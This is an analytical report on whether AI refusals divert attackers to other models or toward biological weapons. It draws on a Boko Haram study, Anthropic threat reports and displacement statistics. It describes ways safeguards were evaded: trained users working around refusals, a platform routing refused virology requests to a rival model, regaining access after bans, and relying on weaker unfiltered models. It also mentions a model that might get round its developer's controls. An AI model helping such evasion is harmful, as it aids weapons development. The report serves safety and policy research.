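Only selected people could use the AI tools. Both Boko Haram factions set up special units that ran accounts on several platforms, passed answers to commanders and trained others. Foreign jihadists, some of them linked to Islamic State, had taught selected commanders how to use AI. So when a model refused a question, the user was often a trained specialist whose job was to get an answer.

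All of this is testimony from former members of the group. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* reviewed the 93-page study and found that many of its central claims could not be independently verified. Juelich had no records from the AI companies and no forensic evidence. She cautions that the interviews show what members believed about AI but can't establish whether it made the group more effective. Some interviewees may have been repeating what they had heard, since most lower-ranking fighters could not use the tools themselves. The accounts are also somewhat old (Premium Times dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, while Modern Ghana puts the latest in mid-2025), so they reveal little about how the group would fare against the safeguards on the newest models.

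Some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, and some also said the group had considered them in the past, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. But the group's use of AI has stayed conventional, and ADF Magazine reports that neither faction has acquired a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. None of the former members quoted in the press connected the interest in mass-casualty weapons with a refusal. If the group was already considering these weapons before it used AI, refusals can't have caused that interest.

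Juelich has warned about chemical and biological weapons but also argues that focusing on them overlooks how extremist groups actually use AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that AI was more likely to improve what groups can already do than to lead to new types of attack. That would fit their past behaviour, as guns and bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*.

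Hackers leave better records because an AI company can examine their requests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% were used to develop attack tools with Claude, mostly malicious software, and 84% were used to seek help avoiding detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, were used for help moving through a network after breaking in.

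The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of that rise, and the ratings relied partly on Claude's judgement. Anthropic also chose accounts it knew enough about to classify, so they are not a random sample. The accounts still show what attackers would lose under a limit on hacking. Most of them wanted help writing software, which many other AI models can also provide.

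### How Boko Haram dealt with refusals

Juelich's interviewees said AI tools sometimes refused questions about weapons, explosives and attack planning, but called the refusals manageable. Trained users found ways around them or asked their foreign trainers for help. If a company blocked an account, they used another.

The group kept asking for the same help with the same kinds of attack, so none of this is displacement. Modern Ghana quotes one former member as telling Juelich, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on." He may have been boasting, but if he was even roughly right, the refusals seldom lasted long enough to make anyone consider a different weapon.

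The factions had subscriptions on several platforms, so they could presumably also take a refused question to another company's model. HSToday describes them moving between accounts, which may or may not have been for different models. Terrorism scholar Daniel Byman explicitly describes terrorist groups as "mixing and matching" AI systems to avoid safeguards, in an article excerpted on the blog skybrian. This is his expert opinion, and he does not count how often it happens.

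### Some subjects are easier to ask about than others

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps online platforms deal with terrorist activity, tested how often AI models refuse dangerous requests. The models fully refused 57% of its prompts overall. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that they refused about 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms.

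One would expect uneven refusals to cause displacement. Someone who can't get help with a bomb might get more help with a chemical weapon without changing models. By this reasoning, a strict limit on explosives combined with a loose one on chemical weapons is worse than moderate limits on both.

The test counted refusals, so it doesn't show that anyone has made this move. A model that doesn't refuse may still give an answer that is vague, wrong or freely available elsewhere. The questions about chemical weapons may also have been milder than those about explosives. The figures above don't include biological weapons, for which the leading developers run additional filters.

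Boko Haram's behaviour is some evidence against displacement. Its members kept asking about explosives, the subject that models in the test refused most often, and did not switch to subjects that models refused less. The comparison is rough because the group may have used older models than those tested. But even when a model refused to help, the group still had working bombs, people who knew how to build them and a war in which to use them.

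### Five cases from biology

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support a biological weapon. The research was dual-use, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. They were in countries where the company doesn't offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

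| Research | What Anthropic's safeguards did | How the work continued |
|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the sensitive requests | A platform passed refused requests to another developer's model |
| Bird flu in mammals | Blocked this work on stronger models | The researcher used Anthropic's weakest models |
| The virus family that includes smallpox | Did not block it | Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
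| Animal venoms | Let most of it through | The researcher built a database and design software |
| Toxins | Let most of it through | The researcher redesigned toxins by computer |

In the last three cases the scientists met little or no resistance, so they had no refusal to react to. Anthropic had designed its biology filter mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. These scientists were experts, mostly studying new compounds or, in the smallpox-family case, ways to weaken a virus.

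The mosquito-borne virus case is the clearest example of model switching. Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the virus more dangerous. When the company investigated, it found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. The platform's developer knew that these customers disliked being blocked, and had built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

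In this case, the platform itself switched between models, so the scientists didn't have to decide to leave Claude, and some may never have known that it would have refused them. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May, the platform's developer regained access within days. The platform then sent only the sensitive requests to more permissive models and used Claude for the rest of the project, including editing the results of the same virus research.

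In the bird flu case, a limit partly worked. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic attributes this to the filters on its stronger models. It estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis, much less than a stronger model could have given. A limit can therefore reduce uplift even when the person continues the same project, because the substitute is worse.

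That estimate comes from the company that built the safeguards, and it covers only what the researcher did with Claude. If the researcher also used another developer's model for the harder questions, the total uplift could have been much larger.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential.

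### Whether anyone turned to biology after a refusal

None of the five biological cases describes a person who came to biology because a model had refused to help with something else. All five involved professional scientists already working in the field. Two of the cases are evidence of model switching.

The people behind the six conventional weapons projects in the same report didn't turn to biology either. In one project, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group kept working on the same weapons, and when a test firing of a rocket apparently failed, its members were asking Claude why within hours. They had also built simulation software that runs without Claude, so losing access altogether would have pushed them toward ordinary engineering tools before another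 kind of weapon.

According to Anthropic, the groups developing weapons already had relevant expertise and access to the hardware. This fits what researchers found about terrorists and criminals before AI, who mostly stayed with methods they knew.

These cases can't show that displacement never happens, because Anthropic chose them for being notable or new, not to find out where refused users go. The 832 banned hacking accounts don't help either. Guru and colleagues sorted the activity using a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, which would have left out any questions about pathogens.

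### Why a hacker would change models first

One of the best-documented examples of model switching in 2026 comes from defenders. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the team first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers.

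The team had an urgent task and a usable alternative, so it switched tools. A criminal hacker in the same position has the same alternative. As Commey reports, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July that the leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. A hacker who loses access to the best model may therefore be able to switch to one that is only about half a year behind.

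The alternatives can also be cheap. The institute estimated that one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use advertised prices and leave out the cost of computers and skilled people. The institute also considers its evidence from long simulated attacks weaker than its evidence from narrower tests. The figures cover only hacking, so they can't show how much worse open-weight models are at helping with biology.

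Open-weight models may also be catching up partly by learning from closed ones. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of secretly collecting Claude's answers on a huge scale to train their own models. Its research suggests that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if few of the answers concern those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. The mechanism is plausible, though Anthropic competes with these companies and so has a commercial reason to stress the danger. If Anthropic is right, a strict limit on Claude becomes less effective as other developers copy Claude's general ability.

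Anthropic also says that two of these companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, quietly sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Someone who left Claude for Moonshot's Kimi model after a refusal might have been talking to Claude again, and might have met the same refusal.

### What providers cannot see

When a refused user stops asking, an AI company can't tell from its records whether the person gave up, went to a competitor or downloaded an open-weight model. A company that treats every abandoned request as a success will overestimate how much its limits deter attackers.

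Attackers' use of open-weight models is the largest gap in the evidence. In one of the conventional weapons cases, a researcher in China used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, while also running a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic could see that the second model existed, but could not directly see what the researcher did with it.

Even on its own service, a company may see only part of what users do. Some business customers have agreements that the company won't store their conversations, and resellers combine many people's requests in one account. The account behind the smallpox-family grant application had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. It would be very hard to tell from such an account whether one person had changed plans or a different customer had sent the next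 request.

These gaps matter more for switches from hacking to biology than for switches between models. The leading closed models already restrict biology, so a hacker who decided to try a biological attack would have good reason to use an open-weight model from the start, where no provider could observe the switch. The lack of any such case in Anthropic's biology section is therefore fairly weak evidence that hackers don't make this switch.

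Interviews avoid this blind spot because a former member can describe every tool the group used. The Boko Haram study is therefore valuable despite its problems, but it covers only one insurgent group, so we can't generalize from it to hackers or to people who want to cause an epidemic.

### When a limit still deters casual users

Commey shows why a limit may be worth having even if determined attackers can find another model. His model compares several ways of releasing a powerful AI system, from controlled access to publishing the weights with few restrictions. It separates sophisticated adversaries, who have the means to look for substitutes, from opportunistic ones, who act mainly when access is easy.

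Under a restriction, each group finds an adequate substitute at some random time. If the rate at which this happens is λ per year, the amount of useful capability that the restriction is still expected to withhold after t years is

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how much the restricted system would have helped. Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95, which means that they find a substitute after about a year on average. The restriction then withholds 39% of the original help after one year and 15% after two. A casual attacker who hardly searches has a rate close to zero, so the restriction continues to withhold nearly all of it.

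The same reasoning applies to safeguards on an open-weight model, which a skilled user can remove. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries will remove them, so these adversaries gain the same help whether or not the developer includes safeguards. They therefore drop out of the comparison. In the simple version of his model, safeguards are worth including if

δ × m + L > f × D + B

On the left, δ is the fraction of casual misuse that the safeguards deter, m is the yearly harm from casual misuse without them, and L is the yearly equivalent of the extra permanent damage from releasing the model without safeguards. The terms on the right are losses from the safeguards. D is the defensive work that people would do with the model, f is the fraction of that work that unnecessary refusals waste, and B is the value of other uses that are lost.

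Commey's baseline sets m at 0.62, L at about 0.05, f at 0.13 and B at 0.06. D comes to 1.5 if a unit of defensive ability prevents as much harm as a unit of attacking ability causes. Safeguards are then worth including if they deter more than about a third of casual misuse, and his baseline assumes they deter 62%. All these numbers are assumptions. If D were twice as large, the safeguards would do more harm than good even if they deterred 62%.

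Commey also ran a more complex version with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was the best policy in only 2.5% of combinations when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter. How quickly sophisticated adversaries found substitutes mattered less. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of combinations when they were slowest and in 12.9% when they were fastest. So in this model the case for a limit depends more on how many casual attackers there are than on whether determined ones can get round it. The percentages depend strongly on the ranges Commey chose, and he doesn't present them as probabilities.

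Nobody has measured how many people are casual in this sense, which is the most important quantity. Commey writes that researchers still need to find out how many attackers depend on easy public access and how much harm they would do. Boko Haram's AI units and the platform for virologists are clearly not casual users. People who are deterred by a refusal are much less likely to appear in an interview study or a company's threat report, because they did nothing further that anyone would notice.

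The model also treats deterred misuse as harm that has simply gone away, which amounts to assuming a diversion share of zero. Displacement can be included by replacing δ × m with

δ × m × (1 − s × k)

where s is the diversion share from the deterred attacks to biological ones, and k is the expected harm of a biological attempt divided by that of a deterred attack. At the earlier rough estimate of two diverted attempts per million, a biological attempt would have to be 500,000 times as harmful on average, counting all the failures, to cancel out the benefit of deterrence completely.

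For casual users, who are unlikely to begin months of laboratory work, even two per million may be too high. An organised group might have the patience and money for that work, but it could also find another model for its hacking, so the limit would seldom stop it. Very few people, then, are both stopped by a limit and able to take up biology. A limit would be more likely to stop an organised group that needs hacking ability only the newest closed models have, because an open-weight model several months behind is no substitute.

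## How a shift toward biology could be detected

An AI company could look for a shift from hacking to biology in records it already keeps. It could follow the accounts it refused, compare biological misuse before and after a limit on hacking took effect, or compare its own figures with those of a company that imposed no such limit. These methods measure only what people ask an AI model, not what they do afterwards. Real biological attacks are too few to show a shift, since the Maryland database has only 28 attacks and attempts since 1990.

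### Following accounts after a refusal

The most direct study would count how many users asked for dangerous help with biology after a model refused to help them with hacking. It would also need to compare them with similar users whom the model did not refuse, because someone who asks about breaking into networks may be curious about pathogens anyway.

A company could match users who were refused with similar users who were not by looking near the point where its filter starts blocking. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A request that barely triggers the filter is very similar to one that barely passes, so any difference in what the two users ask next should mostly come from the refusal. But most people near that point are ordinary programmers, and their behaviour is weak evidence of what committed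 attackers would do.

The study would need to follow a great many accounts. If none of the n accounts it followed turned to biology, the true share of accounts that do could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the 832 hacking accounts that Anthropic banned over a year, that upper limit would be 0.36%. Ruling out 0.009%, the diversion share in the earlier worked example, would require about 33,000 accounts, and ruling out two in a million would require 1.5 million.

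A company would also lose track of many accounts, because it can't follow people it has banned or business customers whose conversations it doesn't keep. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic plans a system that stores those customers' data on their own cloud, where the customers do any human review by default.

A refusal doesn't always stop a user from getting help. When Fable 5 blocked a hacking request after its return in July, it passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, which might still answer it. A study looking for a shift toward biology would have to separate people who got a usable answer from people who got nothing.

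Companies may also monitor an account more closely after refusing a request from it. OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher risk and gives its monitoring systems more context about them. If a refused hacking request leads to closer monitoring, the company will catch more of that person's biology questions even if the person asks them no more often than before.

### Comparing biology before and after a limit

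A before-and-after study needs a known date on which the limit took effect, counts of biological misuse before and after that date, and a detection method that stayed the same throughout. It doesn't need to follow individuals.

Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts in its 30-day sweep. They are mostly civilian science and not confirmed malicious attempts, although Scripps News reported all 35 as potentially concerning. The example below uses 35 only as a plausible monthly count.

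Counts like this vary by chance. If the efforts arise independently at a steady average rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. With an average of 35, the standard deviation is √35, or about 6, so a monthly count from 23 to 47 would be unremarkable.

Suppose a company counts 35 efforts in the month before a limit and 35 + d in the month after. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error, which is the square root of the two counts added together. The smallest significant rise therefore satisfies

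d = 1.96 × √(70 + d)

which gives d ≈ 18.4, a rise of about 53%. In whole numbers, 54 efforts in the second month would be significant and 53 would not.

A study designed around that figure would be unreliable. If the true average rose by exactly 53%, chance would put the observed count below the line about half the time. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which adds 0.84 to the multiplier:

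d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(70 + d)

Now d ≈ 27.7, a rise of about 79%, from 35 efforts a month to about 63.

A limit would have to stop about 14 million hacking attempts in a month to add 28 biological ones, based on the earlier rough estimate of two biological attempts for every million hacking attempts stopped. Even if 0.009% of stopped hacking attempts led to biological ones, the limit would have to stop about 300,000. A one-month comparison could detect a large shift, but it has almost no chance of detecting one as small as the historical record suggests.

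With a full year of data before and after the limit, the same method could detect a smaller rise, of about 20%, or seven efforts a month. But a company changes its models and filters many times in two years, so a rise found this way would have more possible explanations.

The Poisson assumption also makes a shift look easier to detect than it is. One platform can serve dozens of virologists, so discovering one could add many efforts to the count at once. If this clustering doubled the variance, the rise needed for 80% power would be about 120% instead of 79%.

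Another problem is that the sweep covered scientists at state institutions, so a criminal hacker who took up biology would probably never have appeared in it. A useful count would have to cover all users and separate dangerous requests from ordinary research, which would leave a smaller number. If only 7 of the 35 efforts were worrying, for example, the monthly count would have to roughly triple before a study could reliably detect the change.

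### Comparing one company with another

Researchers can estimate what would have happened without the limit by looking at a similar company that didn't impose one. Suppose biological misuse rises from 35 to 50 efforts at the company with the limit and from 35 to 42 at the other. The limit's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 8 efforts. Subtracting removes the influence of anything that affected both companies equally, such as a news story that made people curious about pathogens.

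The comparison works only if the two companies define and detect misuse in the same way and their users followed similar trends beforehand. It also needs more data, because chance affects four counts instead of two. With 35 efforts in each of the other three counts, the fourth would have to rise by about 107% to give an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

Model switching can invalidate the comparison. A hacker refused by the company with the limit may start asking about biology at the one without it. Researchers would then count the extra request at the second company and wrongly conclude that the limit had reduced interest in biology.

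### The weighted displacement quotient

Criminologists face a similar problem when police concentrate on one neighbourhood and crime rises in the next. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, proposed a measure for this called the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It compares a target area A, a nearby area B to which crime might move, and a control area C that the measure shouldn't affect:

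WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The subscript 0 marks the crime count before the measure and 1 the count after it. Dividing by C removes changes that affected every area. The denominator then shows how well the measure worked in the target area, and the numerator shows how crime changed in the adjacent area.

In *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, Cahill (2011) interprets a negative quotient as displacement and a positive one as a diffusion of benefits. A quotient between −1 and 0 means the displacement was smaller than the reduction in the target area. Below −1, the displacement was larger than the reduction, so the measure did more harm than good. Above 1, the nearby area benefited more than the target area did.

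For AI, the areas compared can be subjects, such as hacking and political propaganda. In this example with invented numbers, a company limits help with hacking and counts the malicious attempts it detects. Political propaganda is the control because the limit doesn't apply to it and few hackers would switch to it.

| Attempts detected | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking (A) | 1,000 | 660 |
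| Biology (B) | 50 | 66 |
| Propaganda (C) | 500 | 550 |

The numerator is 66/550 − 50/500 = 0.02, and the denominator is 660/550 − 1,000/500 = −0.8. The WDQ is 0.02 ÷ −0.8 = −0.025, which indicates slight displacement.

The 10% growth in propaganda leads to the same result. Without the limit, hacking and biology would presumably have grown at that rate too, to 1,100 and 55 attempts. The limit therefore removed 440 hacking attempts and added 11 biological ones, and 11 ÷ 440 is 2.5%. With the sign reversed, the WDQ is an estimate of the diversion share.

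However, it is only correct if all 440 hackers stopped. If 400 of them took the same request to another company's model, the limit stopped 40 attempts and the true diversion share is 11 ÷ 40, or 27.5%. A company that sees only its own service can't tell these cases apart, so its WDQ would understate how readily the people it really stopped turn to biology. The WDQ would also miss anyone who took up biology using another company's model.

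The WDQ does not test whether chance could explain the result, and here the 11 extra biological attempts are about the size of ordinary random variation. Cahill treats the WDQ as purely descriptive, able to indicate that displacement may have happened but not to measure its absolute size. If hacking had not fallen relative to the control, there would be nothing to attribute displacement to. Bowers and Johnson built the requirement for such a fall into their reasoning.

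A related measure, the weighted displacement difference, has a test statistic. ArcGIS's *Weighted Displacement Difference Tool Reference* describes it as a check that incidents have fallen overall and not just moved. The measure suits burglaries in neighbouring streets, but here it would treat 11 extra biological attempts as a small offset to 440 fewer hacking attempts, even though the possible harms are very different.

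Cahill looked for displacement in two rings around redeveloped public housing, one reaching 1,000 feet and the other 2,000. An AI study could similarly calculate the quotient for fraud, chemistry and biology separately. If hackers prefer what they already know, displacement should be largest toward fraud.

### Restrictions from 2026 that could serve as tests

Several companies changed access to their models on known dates this year, but none of the changes is a clean test.

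| Date in 2026 | What changed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | Removed help with every subject |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned with a stricter hacking filter | Only three days of earlier use to compare with |
| 1 September | OpenAI announced limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking help | The public never had this help |
| 30 September | Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public | The public never had this model |
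| 20 November | Planned end of some Daybreak Blue access for individuals | Users are vetted defenders |

The suspension of Fable 5 has the clearest dates. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model was available again on 1 July.

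The suspension is still a poor test of displacement to biology. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and strong limits on hacking, so users mainly lost a better general-purpose model. They also had substitutes. Anthropic tested the technique that had alarmed the government and found that several weaker models, including ones from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same software flaws. The suspension would be more useful for studying how users switch between models, at least until 26 June, when OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the government (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

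Fable 5's return is a better starting point because Anthropic tightened the hacking filter then but did not announce a change to the biology filter until 7 August. For about five weeks, the hacking limit was the main new restriction. The three days before the suspension are too short a baseline, so researchers would also have to use requests to Anthropic's other models.

OpenAI set Astra's limits before release, so no users had its advanced hacking help and then lost it. People may react less to never having something than to losing something they rely on. Google's decision, reported in AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), has the same weakness. Anthropic is also a bad comparison for Astra, because it loosened its own hacking safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Fable 5.1 can look for software flaws but not write attacks that exploit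 them.

A company can run the same test in reverse when it loosens a limit. If limits on hacking push people toward biology, relaxing them should bring some back. On 10 August OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue, which gives defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its separate hacking filters, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The change planned for 20 November affects individuals but not institutions, which makes institutions a natural comparison group. Vetted defenders are very unlikely to attempt a biological attack, but a company could use the change to check whether its detection methods work.

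### Other reasons the count might change

A change in detection can easily affect the number of recorded biology requests more than any displacement does. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the model's biology filter in August. A study that counted blocked biology requests would therefore find a huge drop that month, even if users had asked exactly the same questions. OpenAI has widened its monitoring, which tends to uncover more misuse. By 18 November it covered most internal and external uses of the company's models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Researchers can correct for such changes by running one fixed version of a filter over stored conversations from before and after the change, but only where the company kept them.

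A model that is much better at biology will attract more biologists, some of them doing worrying work, whether or not the company limits hacking in the same release. The total number of users may also grow, and a study can partly correct for this by counting misuse per active user.

News coverage can prompt questions too. In September, Scripps News carried a report on biological misuse of Claude that quoted a former Anthropic employee's warning about "extinction-level bioweapons". Some readers probably asked a chatbot about it out of curiosity. A study of Astra's limits would pick up those questions within weeks of its starting date.

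Users who leave can hide displacement completely. Suppose a company with stricter limits loses 7 of its 35 monthly biological efforts to a rival, while 7 hackers take up biology on its service. Its monthly count stays at 35.

Random assignment would deal with most of these problems. A company could switch on a new hacking filter for a random half of its accounts two weeks before the rest, then compare the biology questions from the two halves. New models, news and growth would affect both halves equally, though people could still leave or open a second account. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, a study of the Minneapolis Hot Spots Experiment in policing, found that research designed to detect a measure's main effect is usually weak at detecting displacement, and called for studies built for that purpose. Delaying the filter would leave some hackers with more help for two weeks,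 so a delay is easier to justify for a minor tightening than for a dangerous new capability.

### Who holds the data

Only AI companies hold the conversations, the refusals, the filters' scores and the signs that several accounts belong to one person. Governments hold police and intelligence files, which may show whether someone who asked about a pathogen also tried to obtain it. Companies that make synthetic DNA hold order records. A study of displacement would have to combine these records, because a person may be refused by one AI company, ask about biology at a second and order materials from a third company.

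According to a RAND report described in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, signals of an attack that look ambiguous to each company can form a recognisable pattern when analysed together. This requires a central system that no single organisation can provide.

Companies already share some findings. Anthropic told the affected AI companies and government authorities about the platform that passed its refused virology requests to a competitor. It has also promised to notify the US government quickly about significant misuse patterns and to send it threat reports before publication. But these disclosures cover notable cases, and measuring a diversion share also requires the total number of people refused, including those who did nothing remarkable afterwards.

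If companies also shared those totals, using common definitions and giving the dates of every filter change, researchers could compare providers properly. Matching refused accounts across companies, for instance through encrypted payment details, would show whether a user who disappeared from one service had reappeared at another with the same request or a different one. This would be the first direct way to distinguish model switching from cross-domain displacement. But it would expose many innocent people's refused requests to more organisations, and it would miss users with false identities and anyone running an open-weight model at home.

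## What displacement means for biological risk thresholds

Nobody has measured how many hackers take up biology after an AI model refuses to help them, but developers still have to decide when a model's biological abilities call for stronger safeguards. They compare the model with capability thresholds, most of which describe what a model would enable a particular kind of person to do.

### How developers define the thresholds

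OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts biological and chemical weapons in one category with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help toward making a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". OpenAI measures the help against what a novice could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. A model reaches Critical if it enables experts to develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or if it could carry out the whole process itself through connected equipment.

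The same definitions appear as Tiers 2 and 3 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU law. The older framework sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer one includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the older framework, but no replacement appears to be public yet.

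Anthropic's two thresholds are CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for new ones. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company worries about individuals or small groups with limited resources using known weapons, and about moderately resourced teams, possibly with expert backing, using new weapons that might cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic estimates both how much its own models add to the risk from other developers' models and how large the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

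Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, has a "critical" level and, since April, a lower "tracked" level. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a model reaches the critical level if its help to people with low to medium resources adds expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches the tracked level if the expected harm from helping the same people is significant but not severe. Google measures this help against a world without generative AI.

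| Threshold | Whose ability | Compared with | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices making known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Strong safeguards against misuse before release, and protection of the weights |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts making new threats, or the model alone | No baseline stated | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
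| Anthropic CB-1 | Individuals and small groups, known weapons | Risk from other developers' models | Live filters, vetting of exempted users, protection of the weights |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Moderately resourced teams, new weapons | Risk from other developers' models | Possibly the same kinds of measures |
| Google tracked | People with low to medium resources, significant harm | No generative AI | Safeguards in proportion to the risk |
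| Google critical | People with low to medium resources, severe harm | No generative AI | A documented safety case and stronger protection of the weights |

The CB-2 entry is vague because Anthropic judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not give well-resourced teams uplift in making new weapons. The company was therefore only monitoring for that ability and named filters as a possible later measure. It has since released stronger models.

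None of these definitions mentions displacement. OpenAI does link hacking to its other risk categories, warning that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get round the company's controls, making every other risk harder to manage. That warning concerns the model's own actions rather than attackers changing their plans.

The companies partly account for model switching. OpenAI's and Google's baselines exclude today's chatbots, so a model's rating doesn't fall when a rival's model catches up. The companies consider rival models later, when they choose safeguards. Google, for example, may decide that releasing a model adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already public. This comparison helps a company judge how much its limits on biology achieve, but not whether its limits on hacking push anyone toward biological weapons.

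### The break-even diversion share

A limit on hacking can do more harm than good if enough of the people it stops turn to biology. Suppose it stops N hacking attempts with an expected harm of h each, and so prevents N × h of harm. By the earlier formula it also adds N × s × p × H, where s is the diversion share, p the chance that a diverted attempt succeeds and H the harm from a success. The limit makes things worse overall when

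s × p × H > h

and the break-even diversion share is therefore

h ÷ (p × H)

N appears on both sides and cancels out, so the break-even share stays the same however many hackers evade the limit by switching models.

The table uses invented values of $1 million for h and $1 trillion for H. It shows the break-even share for three values of p, and how much harm a limit would add for every $100 of harm it prevents at the two diversion shares from the earlier example with 1,000 people. The higher share is based on the assumption that hackers spread over the other options in proportion, while the lower one reflects their motives.

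| Chance that a diverted attempt succeeds | Break-even share | Harm added per $100 prevented, at 0.25% | Harm added per $100 prevented, at 0.009% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | $0.25 | $0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | $25 | $0.90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | $250 | $9 |

If one diverted attempt in a million succeeds, the limit is worth having even if every hacker it stops turns to biology. If one in a thousand succeeds, the answer depends on what share of the stopped hackers turn to biology. The limit does two and a half times as much harm as good if that share is 0.25%, but keeps 91% of its benefit if the share is 0.009%. The lower share is much more believable, because the higher one implies that ordinary thieves would become terrorists. At 0.009%, the limit would do net harm only if more than about one diverted attempt in 90 succeeded. The historical record suggests a rough estimate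 of two stopped hackers in a million turning to biology, and at that share half of all diverted attempts would have to succeed to cancel out the limit's benefit.

The break-even share depends as much on H as on p. An H of $1 trillion is meant to represent the cost of an epidemic, but most past biological plots involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. The anthrax letters of 2001 cost around $1 billion. If H is $1 billion and p is one in a thousand, the break-even share is 100%. An analyst who uses the cost of a pandemic for H should therefore count only diverted attempts that could start one.

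The harm prevented by stopping a hacking attempt also varies. If a limit mostly stops minor hacking that would do $10,000 of harm per attempt, the break-even share falls to 0.001% when p is one in a thousand. But people who commit minor hacking are presumably among the least likely to attempt a biological attack, so the actual diversion share should fall too.

The formula also assumes that the people who don't turn to biology do nothing. If they do other harm instead, with an average of r for each stopped attempt, the break-even share becomes

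(h − r) ÷ (p × H)

For example, if fraud replaces half the harm prevented by limiting hacking, the break-even share is halved. A full accounting would also subtract the harm to legitimate users who lose access. Any diffusion of benefits would raise the break-even share.

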